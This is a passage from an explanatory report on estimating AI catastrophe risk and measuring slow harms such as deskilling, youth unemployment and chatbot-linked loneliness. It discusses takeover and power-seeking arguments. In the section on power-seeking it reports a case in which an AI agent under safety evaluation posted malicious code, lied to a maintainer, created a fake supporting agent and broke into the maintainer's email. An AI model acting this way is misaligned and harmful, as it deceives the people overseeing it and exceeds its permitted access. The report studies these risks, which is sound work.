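| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

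The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe in two futures. Under *business as usual*, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the estimated chance of catastrophic harm from the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
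|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" means people using AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems being able to do things like deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or the AI's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or countries to deploy AI first, which is more a cause of harm than a harm itself. The order of the five means little, because their average severity differs by only 0.05 on a five-point scale.

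Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five still exceeded 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 remained at 5% or more.

Three of those five usually build up slowly. One expert thought the concentration of power would be especially hard to reduce because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to capture its benefits. The panel offers some support for the university's concern with slow damage, because ordinary policy may reduce it less than it reduces the risk from a race between companies, where the estimate fell by 10 points. The support is weak, though. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. They also used 10% only as a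 reference line, and a small change to the scale could move a risk across it.

### Why 21.5% is not a chance of extinction

A million deaths would be an appalling disaster, but it is about one person in 8,000. A catastrophe on this scale could also involve no deaths. An expert might reach $100 billion by adding up ordinary crime over five years, without imagining any single disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the FBI alone recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses would total nearly $105 billion over five years, though AI accounts for only part of them. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cost more than that each year.

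The official can't add the percentages either, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The total would also depend on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure and warned that catastrophes are probably correlated.

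The results also depend on who answered. The panelists were AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and each rated the areas they worked in and may have worried about most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They noted that earlier forecasting exercises, some with a threshold of about 800 million deaths, had produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

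### What the scale does to slow harms

Experts can measure some harms in deaths or dollars, but the catastrophic level for damage to public information is a "global breakdown of truth and trust", which they have to interpret. Two experts who expected the same future for the news could disagree about whether it fit that description. Saeri and colleagues conceded that some experts may have relied on whatever was easiest to quantify, and that security disasters are easier to picture than gradual social and economic change. The same level may also represent different amounts of harm in different areas. Saeri and colleagues suggested that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, in which case the scale understates how bad such a slow harm would be if it happened.

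The rankings for overreliance on AI are the clearest sign of a problem. Overreliance came 8th of 24 when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggested that risks outside an expert's own field may seem more vivid, or that the experts cared about things the scale did not capture. The second explanation fits overreliance well, because their definition of it includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, yet none of the ten areas of harm covers friendships, lost skills or dependence. An expert who expected companion chatbots to make millions of people lonelier would have had no obvious place to record that.

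"Loss of consensus reality", which covers the breakdown of a shared understanding of the facts, fared better when experts could name their own concerns. It was a top-three concern for 21.6% of them, the same share as dangerous capabilities.

The 2030 deadline also lowers the ratings for slow harms. In the toy model of damage and repair, the society that collapses in year 20 has only slightly more damage after five years than the one that survives. An expert who foresaw such a collapse would still have to give it a low rating for 2030. The panel's low ratings for slow harms are therefore poor evidence that those harms are small.

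### A tournament that did not settle the matter

In 2022, FRI tried to get experts and superforecasters to persuade one another. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of structured debate among 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had incentives to forecast well and to give reasons that improved others' forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped the groups would converge, but they did not. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the median expert ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. FRI published the results in 2023, but the forecasts had closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

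Some of the short-range questions have since resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

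The experts' better forecasts about AI may not be a good reason to prefer their 3%, because they were less accurate than the superforecasters about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts may have expected technology in general to advance faster, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of extinction risk.

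Waiting to see whether humanity survives will not help much in judging forecasts of extinction. One common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009 and one of 0.38% about 0.00001. Both scores are nearly perfect, and nobody could tell from that one result which forecaster had understood the risk.

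### Estimates more than a thousandfold apart

FRI returned to the subject in May and June 2026, surveying its regular panel. It defined an AI catastrophe as AI directly killing, within a five-year period, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The median expert put the chance of this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progressed slowly and remained a capable assistant. If AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates rose to 1%, 5% and 10%.

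Christiano's 10% chance of a takeover within a year is far higher and covers a much shorter period. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he added that the risk would be significantly greater if companies took no precautions that slowed them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if they did not slow down. Wells reported that he told the Toronto audience that takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. That is equivalent to about 21% a year, so his two statements are consistent.

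The last column below gives the constant yearly risk that would produce each estimate. The actual risk will surely change over time, but the conversion allows a rough comparison.

| Who estimated it | Event | By | Estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
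| FRI's experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| FRI's experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |
| Delphi panel, 2025, dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% | 4.7% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Late 2027 | About 10% | 10% |

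The highest yearly figure is about 2,000 times the lowest, partly because the figures are for different events. Causing a million deaths is easier than killing everyone, and a takeover might leave most people alive.

Definitions explain only part of the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) estimates and the Delphi panel's. FRI also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did, a 25% chance of happening by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths and an earlier deadline. The Delphi question also had verbal thresholds, which FRI's lacked, and these may account for some of the difference, but the Delphi panel also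 seems to have been more worried.

People also disagree about how fast AI will progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gives its panel's spring 2026 predictions of when most panel members would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Christiano thinks something more powerful might exist by late 2027. By FRI's figures, rapid progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe by five over the century and by about twelve before 2030.

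The panel's expectations have been moving closer to his. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both groups raised their forecasts of AI's importance by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. They also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, testers reported a model with that success rate on tasks of just over three hours.

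Forecasters also disagree about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Some of FRI's panel expected this in their written reasons, but Vredenburgh's account of societies that quietly absorb small accidents is a reason to doubt it. The panellists also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some thought AI would be involved in almost any future disaster, while others treated nuclear war or a natural pandemic as largely separate. People who expect the same events may therefore give an official different estimates of "AI risk".

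Christiano's estimate deserves some weight because he changed his mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) noted that he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and become safe. Constantin reported that Christiano changed his mind partly because of hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. Those results are good evidence of capability, but weaker evidence of whether such systems would try to take control. The estimate is also one man's judgement, and journalists have more reason to report a board member who says 10% than one who says 0.1%.

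### Would a capable AI seek power?

Many of the high estimates depend on an argument that the philosopher David Thorstad examines closely in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He begins with six claims from another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith: (1) by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build aligned agents, which have the goals people want, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned agents seek power over people; (5) this grows until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe.

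The claims about alignment and power rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as power, are useful for almost any final goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough to support those claims. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument depends on a much stronger claim, that many kinds of agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

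One argument for this stronger claim is that training gives AI the wrong goals. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad replies that language models do not take instructions so literally. When he put the scenario to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He grants that simple systems have learned odd goals (one agent collected keys and ignored the chests they opened), but thinks such errors become rarer as training broadens.

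The other defence is a 2021 mathematical proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, keeping options open is at least as good as closing them off. For example, suppose that shutting down leads an agent to one final state, while staying on lets it choose among three others. Shutdown comes first in only a quarter of the possible rankings of the four states, so under most rankings the agent would rather stay on.

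Thorstad has three objections. First, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which is not the same as wanting to disempower humanity. Second, counting states gives absurd results. If the shutdown state is replaced with a "Dreamland" of nine harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep for ever, three-quarters of the rankings favour going there. If the theorem predicts behaviour, a safe exit is therefore easy to build. If a clever agent would not be swayed by the extra states, then counting states does not predict behaviour. Third, and most damaging, the number of possible rankings that favour an act is little evidence of which ranking an agent has. A man who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but adding crimes to that list does not make him more likely to commit one.

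These objections succeed against the idea that a drive for power follows from having goals at all, but they are less effective against worries about how companies actually train AI. Hinton told the Toronto audience that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things". A model that can explain why deception is wrong may still deceive people when a task rewards it. Christiano described a case that bears directly on Thorstad's chat with GPT-4o. As Field (2026) recounted in *'Sock puppets'*, a Claude agent in a UK government safety evaluation posted malicious code online to complete a challenge. When the human maintainer got in its way, the agent lied, created a second agent that posed as a user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

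Thorstad could answer that this agent was trying to finish a task and showed no sign of seeking to rule the world. He would be right, and no recorded example comes close to the ambition in his stronger claim. But Carlsmith's argument requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power, whereas Thorstad asks for a tendency shared by a wide range of agents. If companies deploy many different systems, the few that seek power matter more than the typical system.

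Thorstad also asks for an argument as strong as the policy interest that the risk now attracts. An official deciding whether to pay for precautions can act on a weaker one. In the six-step example, if Thorstad persuaded the official to cut the power-seeking step from 80% to 10%, the total would fall from 26% to about 3%. That is a large change, but the remaining risk still justifies planning. The objections also don't address other routes to catastrophe, such as a person deliberately engineering a pandemic with AI's help, which wouldn't require the AI to seek power.

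### Carrying a range forward

The official's first task is to define the event, threshold and date, and to set aside any estimate that does not state all three. For the biosecurity agency, the event might be a pandemic that somebody designs with AI and that kills at least a million people by 2030. None of the panels estimated the chance of that exact event. The Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks can serve as the high end, because it also covers autonomous weapons and purely financial losses. FRI's 0.08% for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, if progress is slow, can serve as a cautious low end.

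The estimates range from 0.08% to 21%, and it is better to carry both ends through the rest of the analysis, with a middle value of about 1%, than to average them into one figure. The ordinary average is about 10.5%, while the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same way at either end, is 1.3%. The choice between them changes the answer eightfold, and the evidence doesn't show which is right. If the agency's proposal deserves money even at 0.08%, the official can decide without settling the true figure. If it deserves money only above 5%, it is worth paying someone to investigate whether the chance is that high.

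Each figure should include its date and the expected speed of AI progress, because a new model can make it obsolete within months. Harms without a usable probability also need a line. For the university's proposal, the official should write "not yet estimated" and leave the number box empty, because a zero would be used in every later calculation as if it had been measured.

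## Measuring harms that are already happening or building slowly

The victims the consumer charity is concerned about already exist, and some have reported their losses, so the official can start by counting these reports. Nobody can count losses of public trust in the same way.

### Where incident counts come from

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines how two public databases collect accounts of harm from AI. Volunteers send reports, mostly news articles, to one of them, the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which describe a distinct incident. In 2026 it held 1,460 incidents. Just 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so it depends on few people.

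The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the largely automatic AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Language models read clusters of news articles and sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and irrelevant stories. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The same harm can be counted twice because the software works in four-day windows. If a newspaper reports a death and then covers the lawsuit months later, the monitor can record two incidents. It also picks up general stories about a danger, with no particular victim.

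A count from either database may rise because AI does more harm per use, because more people use it, or because journalists have become more interested. California's records allow a rare check, since companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and their mileage once a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no linear relationship. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199. Some mismatch was inevitable, because the database also covers crashes outside California. Still,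 if a count based on press coverage barely tracks crashes on public roads, it is unlikely to track less visible harms any better.

### Dividing by use

The usual correction is to divide the harm by *exposure*, the number of occasions on which it could have happened. In California, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while companies drove more miles, so incidents per million miles fell, although chance could explain a fall of that size.

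Mengesha and colleagues applied the same idea to chatbots and self-harm. They estimated the number of American conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot had encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. No company publishes that number, so they derived it from other figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to their estimate of the number of chatbot users in the United States, then used OpenAI's figures for how often its models gave a bad response.

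| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Those with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The bottom row suggests that each conversation had become safer, and that the total in the middle row rose because so many more people were having them. The total alone would make it look as if chatbots had become more dangerous. Officials need the share to judge whether safeguards work, and the total, which rose by 1.6 million conversations, to decide how many crisis counsellors to pay for.

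The inputs are weak, though. The 60% comes from OpenAI's tests on conversations it described as challenging, and Mengesha and colleagues assumed that it held for all such conversations, with every company's chatbot, from January 2024 to July 2025. The whole improvement therefore depends on OpenAI's report that its models responded better in the last five months of 2025. After allowing for errors in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave a weight of only 58.6% to the conclusion that harm per conversation was falling while use grew. They gave 9.8% to the conclusion that both were rising, and the remaining 31.6% to no conclusion. An average can also improve while one group does worse. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, and nobody knows whether the share of harmful responses fell for them.

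Rates are harder to calculate for deliberate harm, because criminals do not publish the number of people they tried to cheat. Mengesha and colleagues could not say whether deepfake scams were becoming more or less harmful per attempt. For cloned-voice fraud, they could do so only by dividing by a population much larger than the one criminals had targeted. The charity should therefore give the official the number of victims and the amount of money lost, and make no claim about whether the fraud is becoming more effective.

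### Harms that nobody reports

A harm reaches a database only if somebody detects it, recognises that AI was responsible, records it and passes the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and its definition of an incident has to cover the case. If half of the harms that reach each of these six stages pass it, one in 64 ends up in the database. If 90% pass each stage, more than half end up there. Two equally common kinds of harm could therefore differ 34-fold in the counts.

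Lists of AI incidents most easily capture dramatic harms to articulate, English-speaking victims. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few speak English. No applicant can see the pattern or afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. Incident lists also leave out very common harms, but for a different reason. Sexual deepfakes have become so widespread that a survey measures them better.

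Slow harms usually fail at the first two stages. A person who has come to trust the news slightly less has nothing to report, and would not know whether AI was the reason. To measure such a change, a researcher has to choose an indicator, find its level before AI, and show that AI changed it.

### Choosing an indicator

Researchers have produced plenty of AI measurements, but few of them concern slow harm. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 articles published by early 2024. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust in the system, and most examined a model or its output. None covered cultural, socio-economic or political harm. The team also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system to harm that its users later experienced. For example, a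 test can show that a model produces offensive text without showing how that text affects the people who read it.

An obvious indicator may improve while the harm gets worse. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. If doctors come to rely on the marks, their detection rate with AI may rise while their own ability declines. The useful indicator is therefore their detection rate without AI. A *withdrawal study* measures this by testing people before they use AI, while they use it, and after they stop.

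In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported signs of such a loss at four centres in Poland. According to Sánchez's summary in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The Polish study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures.

According to The Hospitalist, the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to take place with or without it. The doctors were still using AI on other patients, so this was not a withdrawal study, although people often describe it as one. The fall was measured between two periods, and patients or workloads may have changed between them. The fall was also larger at centres that had started with higher rates. Lost skill could explain this, but so could luck, because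 a centre with an unusually good first period will tend to do worse in the next one, whatever tools it uses.

Doctors in Norway did have to stop using the AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 of them through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

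| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between those doctors' patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group differed reliably from its starting point once it no longer had AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, likewise called that study's result "a reassuring signal".

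The Norwegian result is good evidence against a large loss of skill within months, but weaker evidence against a small one. The Polish fall was a cut of about 27% in the odds of finding something. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible range ran from a 24% cut in those odds to a 12% rise. That just excludes a fall as steep as the Polish one, but not a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 23%. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss. Each doctor did only between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with AI, which may be too few for their unaided skills to decline.

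### A baseline from before AI

A withdrawal study includes its own baseline. For most slow harms, the baseline has to come from a *long-running panel*, which collects the same information about the same people or firms for years. Someone has to start the panel before anyone knows what it will be needed for. The study of young people's jobs shows how important such a panel is.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, with jobs such as software development and customer service ranking high. They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across their sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

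Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose 10% in the other three fifths. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, while dismissals did not rise. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

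The measured fall in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI depends on the starting date. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, had risen about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below that level. A chart that began in mid-2020 would show only the 30-point fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could see the earlier rise only because part of their panel went back to 2018.

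The main rebuttal also used a longer baseline. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, studied unemployment insurance claims from 2015 onwards. They found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and then levelled off. More than ten million LinkedIn profiles showed that people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and these gaps also opened before ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT's release is a "faulty natural experiment" for judging AI's effect on jobs.

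The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Unemployment claims count people who have lost a job, but the payroll gap comes from people firms never hired, and many new graduates are not eligible for benefits. The LinkedIn evidence is harder to reconcile with a decline that began when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so something else probably started it. But those career histories end in December 2024, and the payroll gap kept widening for another year and a half.

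Panels can also mislead, because their members may not resemble the wider population. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and its main version includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout. From 2022 to 2024, it shows young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations falling 13 points behind the least exposed. The Census Bureau's national American Community Survey shows a gap of 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers.

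### Showing that AI was the cause

Even a perfect baseline shows only that something changed. To find out why, researchers often start by adjusting for other explanations. The table gives Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates of how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind that in the least exposed fifth by June 2026.

| What the estimate allows for | Gap |
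|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points |
| How sensitive each occupation is to interest rates | 18 points |
| How much of each occupation people do from home | 15 points |
| The share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three together | 8 points, and no longer statistically reliable |

It is hard to know whether to adjust for degrees. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or demand for graduates weakened for other reasons unrelated to AI, the adjusted estimate of 9 points is better. But language models are especially good at what people learn from textbooks. If AI is replacing graduates for that reason, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore give a range from 9 to 18 points.

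The two teams disagree more sharply about the role of interest rates, which the US central bank began raising in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues let exposed occupations respond to the rate in their model, they found no significant separate effect for the period after ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied, in effect, that the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall. They conceded that their measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not describe office work well.

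Their best evidence that AI is a cause is that declines among the youngest workers are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, not where they use it to help with one. The association weakens steadily with age. An interest-rate shock would not obviously produce this pattern. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses industry-level employment figures for American states, also found the relative decline concentrated among the youngest workers.

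A more direct test is to ask which firms use AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including accountants, journalists and software developers. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), they reported that two years after ChatGPT's release, using a chatbot had no effect on earnings or hours, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They too found that young people's employment had declined in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots had cut their young staff no more than other workplaces had.

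This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline, but it has two gaps. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect on both groups, such as when a firm stops hiring juniors because it expects to buy AI next year. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that makes this less likely: employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of its abilities but did not change their hiring plans. The official can reasonably accept that fewer young people are getting exposed jobs, at least at large American firms, and should carry forward a range for AI's share of the shortfall, from none to nearly all.

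As 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier. Chatbots may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to chatbots, or something else, such as a move to a new town, may have caused both. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations, however many people answer it.

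A *randomised trial* can show whether something causes harm, because chance decides who is exposed to it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults use a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

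The result that attracted most attention was that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less. Participants chose how long to chat rather than being randomly assigned a time, so this result has the same weakness as the Gallup survey. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare kinds of chatbot but not show the effect of having one. Four weeks is short for a harm that may take years to develop. A trial of individuals also cannot detect a change in a whole social circle, such as friends who stop calling because they are all talking to chatbots.

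### What Facebook's college years made possible

Some of these limits disappear when a technology reaches whole communities at different times. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this *staggered rollout* in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). They combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health that had begun before Facebook existed. They then compared how students' mental health changed at colleges that had just gained access with how it changed at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average. On an IQ test it is 15 points.)

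The design addresses all three problems. The survey supplied an indicator and a baseline, and the colleges still waiting for Facebook showed what would probably have happened without it. Because nearly everybody at a college could join at once, the comparison also captured effects on a student's whole social life. It still relies on the assumption that the early and late colleges would otherwise have followed similar paths. It also measures the effects of an early, simple website on students within a few years, so the results may have little bearing on a phone app used by teenagers today.

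Braghieri and colleagues published their result 18 years after Facebook's launch, when it had billions of users. The study could have come earlier, since the rollout and most of the survey data were complete by 2008. It was possible only because, by chance, Facebook expanded in stages while other people were running a suitable survey.

ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day, so researchers cannot measure the effects of chatbots in general by comparing places that got them early with places that got them late. But schools, hospitals and benefits offices are still adopting particular AI systems one by one. If a government introduced a system in 200 offices over two years and chose the order at random, researchers could compare the offices that had it with those still waiting, at little extra cost. The official funding the system could make this a condition of the money.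 The comparison would end once the last office had the system, so it would miss effects that take a decade to appear.

### Small shifts in large populations

An effect of 0.085 standard deviations is small enough for most studies to miss. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With two equal groups, the number of people they then need is roughly

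people per group = 15.7 ÷ (shift in standard deviations)²

An effect one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people to detect, because the shift is squared. The last column of the table shows how many more people, out of a billion, would drop below a point two standard deviations under the original average. About 23 million are already below it. The column assumes that wellbeing is normally distributed and falls by the same amount for everyone.

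| Shift | People needed per group | Extra people below the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 44 million |
| 0.085 | 2,200 | 5 million |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 2.8 million |

A shift of 0.05 would be too small to notice in any one person's life, and a study with a few hundred participants would probably report no effect. But in a population of a billion, the same shift would push 2.8 million more people into a very bad state.

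An average can also hide harm concentrated in a small group. Suppose that 95% of people were unaffected and the other 5% each fell by one standard deviation. The average shift would again be 0.05, but about 6.8 million people would cross the line. Researchers who looked only at the average could not tell the two situations apart, which is a good reason to study heavy users and teenagers separately.

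These numbers help in interpreting a null result. If Fang and colleagues had only compared their three types of chatbot, with about 327 people each, the smallest difference they could have reliably detected would have been about 0.22 standard deviations. They also measured loneliness at the start, which let them detect smaller differences, but they could still easily have missed an effect the size of Facebook's. The official should therefore ask of any study that found nothing how large an effect it could have missed, because "no significant effect" is close to uninformative without that figure. Humlum and Vestergaard usefully provide theirs, which is 2% of earnings.

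A larger sample does not fix a bad comparison. Treated as a simple random sample, Gallup's 16,000 respondents would be enough to detect a difference in loneliness of about 0.05 standard deviations between those who had used AI as a companion and those who had not. The survey would still not show whether the loneliness or the companion use came first.

### When weak evidence invents a harm

Slow harms are hard to detect, and a small study that appears to find one may greatly exaggerate it or get its direction wrong. Suppose the true shift is 0.05 and a researcher compares two groups of 63. The study will produce a statistically significant result only about 6% of the time. When it does, the estimate will be at least 0.35 in size, seven times the true shift, and in about one case in five it will have the wrong sign. If journals and newspapers prefer striking results, these are the ones officials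 will hear about.

Measuring many things has a similar effect. If the university tracked 20 independent indicators of public trust and none had changed, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one appeared to have changed.

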